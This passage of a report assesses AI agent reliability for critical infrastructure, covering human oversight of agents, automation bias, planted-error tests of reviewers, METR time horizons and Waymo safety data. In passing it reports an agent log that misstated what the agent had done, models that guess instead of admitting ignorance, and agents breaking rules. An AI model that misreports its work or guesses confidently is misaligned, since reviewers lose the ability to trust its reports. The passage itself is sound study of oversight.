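Running both versions on the same live requests is a good way to rebuild that record. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends comparing a fixed system with an updated one to separate the effects of the update from changes in the surroundings. The old control-room agent could keep working while the new one ran in shadow mode. If they disagreed on 2% of a month's 6,000 requests, engineers would have 120 cases to examine. If both got worse at once, the cause would more likely be the network or the requests. Engineers should also check some of the cases where the versions agree,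 because both could be making the same mistake.

### Incident records

Public incident reports can alert an operator to failures that its own agent hasn't had yet. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reported incidents involving AI agents for *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They had to correct 76 records after checking them against more detailed sources, and could verify 244 in all. Of these, 199 met their criteria for further study, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026.

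These counts can't show whether agents are becoming more or less reliable, because nobody knows how many decisions agents made in either year. If agents made five times as many decisions while reported incidents doubled, the rate of reported incidents per decision would have fallen. Reporting may have changed too. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that incident records depend heavily on news coverage, so a blackout would probably appear in them but a blocked switching order would not.

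Classifying incidents is also difficult. Two AI models independently labelled each of the 253 incidents, and a third settled disagreements on 134 of them. Agreement, measured by kappa, was highest (0.88) on whether there was an attacker and lowest (0.65) on whether the agent's own decision caused the harm. An operator needs to answer the second question before deciding whether to repair the agent, its tools or its instructions.

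An operator's records can be much more informative, because the operator knows how many requests the agent handled and can keep the inputs, the proposed action, the gate's response and the result. Several operators could pool such records if they agreed on what counts as a failure and reported the number of decisions. Ten control rooms like the hypothetical one would together receive about 7,300 dangerous requests a year. They could then test for a miss rate of one in 1,000 in five months instead of four years, provided they all ran the same version of the agent and their networks were similar enough to combine the results.

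## How reliable are the people who check agents or do the same work?

Human reliability matters to an operator in two ways. If engineers review an agent's recommendations, the safety of the whole system depends partly on how many of the agent's mistakes they catch. Their own error rate is also an obvious standard for the agent to meet, since people would usually do the work otherwise. Skill at doing the work can differ a lot from skill at checking it. An engineer may be excellent at deciding outage requests but poor at spotting one wrong decision in a long list of right ones.

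Operators already rely heavily on people to check their agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs its own tests.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, even when it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people were most likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot else to think about.

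*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how an AI system's advice affected pathology experts' estimates. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first without the advice and then with it. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched from one side of a 25% threshold to the other to agree with the AI. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38, a net increase of nine errors.

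The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560 cases). This probably understates the danger, because the 560 cases include some where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had contradicted a correct expert in only 100 cases, for example, the experts would have given way in 38% of them. Operators need the rate for cases like these, because a reviewer matters only when the agent is wrong.

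Explanations don't reliably help people catch an AI's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations. It also cites trials in which doctors working with an AI model were not clearly better than the model alone, which suggests that the doctors either missed many of the model's errors or added their own.

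An agent's work is harder to check than a single answer because the mistake may be in any of dozens of steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 participants, of people supervising an agent that operates a web browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could read the agent's log, edit its plan or take over. The person and agent got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the prices of aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items, but the basket contained only two.

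For the last study, the researchers designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right. With twelve participants, the study was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is worrying.

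People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A control-room agent's process could also look reasonable if it ran every required simulation in the right order but used an outdated model of the network.

### Too little time and too few errors

Time pressure didn't change how often the pathology experts switched to a wrong answer, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did. Outside the laboratory, people may check less. Users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reported reading an agent's work less carefully when they were rushed or the stakes seemed low, and they didn't always notice they were doing so at the time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep receiving requests for permission stop paying attention to what they approve.

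One remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. Like the cyber agencies, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends choosing them by risk and reversibility, since nobody can approve every action of an agent on long tasks. How much time this saves depends on how well the operator can tell which work needs checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If those shares applied to 200 recommendations a day, engineers with five hours to review them would have just under four minutes for each case with the first system and just over five with the second. A control room would need far more than 76% reliability, so people would have to review a larger share of the work.

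Rare errors are also harder to catch. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points to the vigilance decrement, the decline in a person's attention over long periods of watching. Rarity itself also makes people miss more. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

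An agent that errs once in 50 days gives its reviewers very little practice at catching errors. If five engineers share the reviewing, each will see a mistake about once in 250 days, and in almost any month an engineer who approved everything unread would look just as good as a careful one. Suppose a better model makes a tenth as many errors, but the engineers' miss rate rises from 10% to 30% because they see so few. The errors that get past them then fall by a factor of only about three.

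The engineers may also lose the skill to recognise a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues cite an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are when they have to step in.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An operator can test its reviewers the same way it would test a gate, by planting wrong recommendations that the software can't carry out and counting how many the engineers reject.

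An operator that plants one error a week would have 52 in a year. If the engineers caught 47, their detection rate would be about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 97%. If they also caught nine real errors that year, the agent probably made about ten and the engineers missed one. The operator should also count the good recommendations that engineers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

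This estimate is likely to be too high, because people find common errors more easily. If an agent errs once in 50 days, planting one error a week makes errors about eight times as common for its reviewers. The operator could deal with this by planting errors permanently, so that the measured rate describes the reviewers' normal working conditions. The planted errors would also help keep the reviewers alert.

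Making planted errors realistic is harder. People tend to invent wrong recommendations that are obvious, whereas an agent's real mistakes come with a fluent justification. Mistakes the agent made in shadow mode are a better source, but they include only the ones someone noticed. Like a gate, planted errors also can't reveal a wrong line rating that everyone relies on.

Engineers may also behave differently if they know they are being tested. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had 22 people use manipulative websites themselves and also supervise an agent using them, without telling participants what the study was about. An operator could similarly have engineers decide some outage requests alone and review the agent's decisions on others, to measure how reliable they are at each task. Keeping the test secret would be unwise in a workplace that depends on trust, but the operator could tell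 engineers that it plants errors without saying when.

### Human reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers have estimated human error rates for half a century. In human reliability analysis, they identify the mistakes people could make, work out how each would combine with equipment failures, and estimate its probability. Cooper, Lois and colleagues trace the field's development from a reactor safety study of the early 1970s, and explain that later methods focus more on the conditions that lead people into unsafe actions.

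The classic reference is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). Its final edition, from 1983, gives a person using a written procedure to check someone else's routine work about a one in ten chance of missing an error, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also uses a simpler method called SPAR-H. It starts with a one in 100 chance that a person will misdiagnose a situation and a one in 1,000 chance that they will carry out a chosen action wrongly. Analysts then multiply these figures by factors that depend on the conditions.

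| Condition | Multiplier | Chance of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1% |
| High stress | 2 | 2% |
| Very complex situation | 5 | 5% |
| Poor written procedures | 5 | 5% |
| Barely enough time | 10 | 10% |
| Little training or experience | 10 | 10% |
| Missing or misleading instruments | 50 | 50% |

When three or more conditions are bad, simple multiplication could give a probability above 1, so the method uses a correction. If m is the product of the multipliers, then:

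chance of error = 0.01 × m / (0.01 × (m − 1) + 1)

An engineer in an ice storm might face high stress, a very complex situation and barely enough time. Then m is 2 × 5 × 10 = 100, and the chance of a wrong diagnosis is about 50%.

These planning figures rest partly on expert judgement and describe nuclear plant staff, not people reviewing an AI agent. For a newer method, NRC staff have compiled data on human errors from an extensive literature review. An operator can use such figures as a starting point until it has results from tests with planted errors.

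The handbook also gives formulas for estimating how one person's mistake affects the next person's check. If N is the checker's usual chance of missing an error, the chance after a colleague has missed it is (1 + 6N)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + N)/2 for high dependence. Operators can use these formulas to estimate how many more errors checkers might miss because of automation bias.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* gives the example of a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI system that catches 60%. If their errors are unrelated, only 8% of hazards (0.2 × 0.4) get past both.

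| Dependence | Person's misses when the AI has missed | Hazards missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| Moderate | 31% | 13% |
| High | 60% | 24% |
| Complete | 100% | 40% |

Without the AI, the person would miss 20%. High dependence therefore makes the pair worse than the person alone, and the AI helps only if the person catches more than half of the hazards the AI misses. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. Asking engineers to record their own decision first should reduce the dependence, but it also uses up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

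### What driving records can settle

Driving is the best example of a human baseline in practice, because governments have long records of human crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure bound, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

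Showing an improvement takes longer. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ is the car's lower rate, then:

miles needed = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
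| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Large improvements are much easier to show. The formula is unreliable when there are very few failures, but by an exact calculation, showing an 80% improvement would take about eight million miles for injuries and 580 million for deaths.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven far enough to answer some of these questions. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes per mile than human drivers that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. At intersections, they had 96%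 fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

Waymo has extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo had about three of these serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

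These figures come from the company, but independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion. For *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of Waymo's crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco.

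The data therefore show that Waymo has had fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than the average driver on the city streets where it operates. It is still unclear whether Waymo causes fewer deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but they would have expected only about one at the human rate. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, and the cities have no significant snowfall.

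Waymo's record doesn't apply to other companies' systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Waymo's own record also combines many versions of its software, because splitting the miles by version would make the comparisons less certain.

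The same calculation would apply to a control room, which has far less data. If engineers miss 1% of dangerous outage requests, showing that an agent misses 20% fewer would take about 12,400 dangerous requests, or 17 years at 730 a year. Showing that it misses 80% fewer would take about 630, or ten months. The operator would first have to test engineers on the same kinds of request to confirm the 1% rate.

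### A human baseline or an absolute target

The argument for judging agents against a human baseline is that refusing a better alternative leads to avoidable deaths. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept human drivers' record. Likewise, if a control room rejects an agent with half its engineers' miss rate because the agent falls short of an absolute target, it keeps approving dangerous outages that it could have avoided.

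However, a human baseline can be set too low. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard that Waymo had passed "way too low". Teoh and colleagues point out that average human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating those rates doesn't make a car "safe". Some of Waymo's research uses a stricter baseline, an imagined driver who is never impaired and always watching the hazard. The equivalent in a control room would be a rested engineer with enough time. By the SPAR-H figures, an agent that misdiagnosed a quarter of ice-storm cases would do better than an overwhelmed engineer but still be dangerous.

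An agent and an engineer with the same error rate may also make different errors. Control rooms have had decades to develop procedures for catching human mistakes. For example, a crew reads a switching order back to the engineer. An agent may make a mistake that no engineer would make on the same request, and that no procedure was designed to catch.

Control rooms that use the same agent can also all fail at once. Suppose that each of 20 control rooms has a one in 1,000 chance of approving a dangerous outage during a storm. If their engineers make mistakes independently, two or more rooms will approve one in the same storm about once in 5,000 storms. If all 20 use the same agent and its errors come from a shared fault, all 20 will approve one in the same storm once in 1,000 storms. The average number of dangerous approvals is the same either way, but neighbouring grids normally help one another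 in an emergency, and none of them could if all 20 rooms had made the same mistake.

The number of decisions matters too, because a cheap agent may do work that nobody did before. An agent with half the human error rate that makes ten times as many decisions will make five times as many errors. This risk looks small in driving. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so it would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But an agent that reschedules maintenance every hour instead of every week could easily make more errors in total than the people it replaced.

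An operator should therefore require the agent to do at least as well as rested engineers on each kind of dangerous request. The operator should also set an absolute limit on the total harm from all the agent's decisions in a year, and a separate limit for failures that could hit several control rooms at once.

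## Are more capable agents also more reliable?

Reliability may be a separate property from capability, one that can stay poor while agents learn to do harder work. Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability rose much less than accuracy supports this view. The other view is that progress will remove most of the remaining errors, as it has removed many others, in which case an operator whose agent does worse than a rested engineer could wait for a better model.

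The best evidence for waiting comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It gives agents tasks, mostly in programming, that skilled people have also been timed on. An agent's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and the best model's horizon was then about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

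In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a record of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March her forecasts for software already looked much too cautious, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's earlier calculation, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

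### What a 27-hour horizon means

An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours is expected to fail half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended.

METR also reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Kwa and colleagues' paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. GPT-5's horizons, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Even with an 80% success rate, an agent that made 200 recommendations a day would get 40 wrong.

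METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. An agent that completed all 228 tasks in an earlier version of the test could still have a failure rate of 1.3% under the zero-failure bound, which is 130 times a target of one in 10,000. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

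Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply that AI reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible, which would shorten these horizons however good the agent was.

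Agents have improved less at work that requires judgment than at work a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. A control room has both kinds of work. A simulator can check whether an outage would overload a line, but no program can easily check whether the agent understood an engineer's ambiguous note.

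### A thousand steps in a row

Small error rates compound over a long task. Restoring power after a blackout might take 1,000 steps, counting every reading, calculation and switching command. If every step is necessary, and the agent gets each one right independently with the same probability p, its chance of completing all 1,000 is p¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
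|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99% |
| 99.99999% | 99.99% |

To fail only one such task in 10,000, the agent could make a mistake in only one step in ten million.

Agents can fail less often on real tasks. If an agent errs in one step in 1,000 but notices and corrects 90% of its mistakes, it completes 90% of 1,000-step tasks instead of 37%. Errors may also cluster in a few tasks. An agent that averages one error per task would still complete 90% of its tasks if all the errors fell in the other 10%.

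### The half-life model and its critics

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a version of this calculation fits METR's early data well. In his model, the agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its 50% horizon, T, is then a half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is:

success rate = 2^(−t/T)

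In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. He takes the good fit as indirect evidence that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

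Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). In similar work, Hamilton models the success rate as exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and declines if κ is below 1. Hamilton's values of κ for leading models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9.

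For a given 50% horizon, a declining failure rate means more failures on short tasks. The table extends three curves from a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The middle column uses the type of curve METR fits, with the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve | Declining failure rate (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours | 4.1 hours |
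| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 99.99% | 14 seconds | 1 second | 0.04 seconds |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two, but the 99.99% horizons differ by a factor of more than 300, so an operator can't use any of these curves to predict very rare failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give another reason for caution in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, where they found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes.

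Zhao argues that METR's curve can't show whether the failure rate declines within a task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent would fail 27% of one-hour tasks. Between four-hour and eight-hour tasks, its success rate would fall only from 45% to 36%, a relative drop of about 6% per extra hour. The failure rate would seem to decline, even though it is constant within each task, because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind.

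Repeated runs confirm that tasks differ greatly. On tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of an agent's runs at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests.

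Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Two small open models worked through chains of simple sums, in which each sum used the previous result. In the first experiment, one model attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions, and the model got them right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. In a later experiment, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, not from the request for more answers.

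Multiplying success rates from short tasks can therefore greatly overestimate success on long ones. Squaring the 87% success rate on 24 steps gives a prediction that 76% of runs would complete 48 steps, but Zhao's figures imply that at most about 22% did. Newer and larger models may handle long prompts better, but an operator should test an agent on whole tasks of realistic length.

### How fast errors might disappear

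The half-life model also provides the best argument for patience. With a 27-hour half-life, an agent fails about 2.5% of one-hour tasks. Doubling the half-life eight more times, which would take less than two and a half years at the current pace, would reduce this to one in 10,000. Each further tenfold reduction would take another year. Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold reduction to be about as hard as the last, but the reductions can still follow quickly if models keep improving exponentially.

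This forecast assumes that every kind of failure becomes rarer at the same rate. If one outage request in 1,000 is based on a wrong line rating that the agent cannot check, a more capable model will make the same mistake.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows one way to keep errors from adding up. Its system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

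MAKER asks a language model for one move at a time. Each call includes the current position and the strategy, but not the long history of earlier moves. The system repeats the call and chooses a move by vote. In one version, the first move to receive three votes wins. The system also discards answers that are badly formatted or unusually long, since these are more likely to be wrong.

Voting is very effective against random errors. Suppose that each answer has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. A single answer per move would have practically no chance of completing the puzzle. With voting, a wrong move gets three votes first only about once in 100 million steps, even if all the wrong answers agree:

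10 × 0.001³ = 10⁻⁸

The chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error is then about 99%.

Voting doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. A few moves in the experiment took many more votes than the rest, which suggests that the errors on those moves were not independent. If the model had chosen the same wrong move more often than the right one in one position in 100,000, about ten of the million moves would have been wrong.

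The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the position is always fully known, the strategy allows only one correct next move, and the system can request more answers before choosing one. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle, so the experiment is mainly evidence about controlling errors.

Some infrastructure work has the same features, such as transferring 50,000 equipment records to a new database one by one, or comparing each line of a switching order with a written procedure. Deciding which power lines to switch off in an ice storm is different, because the state of the network is uncertain and each action changes the next decision. Voting could also fail if every vote relies on the same wrong record, which is the common-cause failure that can defeat a gate. METR tries to leave easily divided work out of its tests, and would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems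 as a one-hour task.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An agent that lacks a necessary fact should ask for it or pass the case to a person. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those it could not answer correctly. The results come from two of its reports, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

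| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra both ranked near the top of the firm's general index, but one guessed more than five times as often as the other. The firm ran the models at different effort settings, which may explain part of the difference.

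A model that answers more questions correctly can also give more wrong answers. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and answers 59% of the rest wrongly instead of declining, it makes about six errors per 100 questions. A model that answers only 70% correctly but answers just 4% of the rest wrongly makes about one. The second model would leave far more questions for engineers to answer, but in a control room that is usually better than having more wrong answers.

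General knowledge questions don't show how a model behaves when it doesn't know whether a repair crew has left a line. An operator could test this by removing an essential fact from some requests and counting how often the agent asks for it.

### The trend that would settle the dispute

The best evidence that progress is solving the reliability problem would be a falling rate of severe errors on a fixed set of realistic tasks. METR's time horizons don't provide this evidence, because METR adds harder tasks as models improve and doesn't weight failures by severity. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models broke rules far less often, which is encouraging, but they tested airline bookings and web research, not work in critical infrastructure.

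A group of grid operators could prepare 30,000 outage requests that would be dangerous to approve, including some with missing or misleading records, and establish the right answers by simulation and expert review. They would keep the requests private so that developers couldn't train models on them, and test each new model on the same set with the same tools. An agent that approved 1% of the requests would make 300 dangerous errors. If errors halved every 3.6 months, in line with METR's trend, a model released a year later would make about 30, and one released two years later would make about three.

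If reliability is largely separate from capability, average scores would keep rising while the number of dangerous approvals fell much more slowly or levelled off. The operators should therefore publish the number of dangerous approvals separately from the number of needless refusals. They should also prepare far more than 30,000 requests to follow the trend beyond two years, since a fall from three errors to one could easily be luck.
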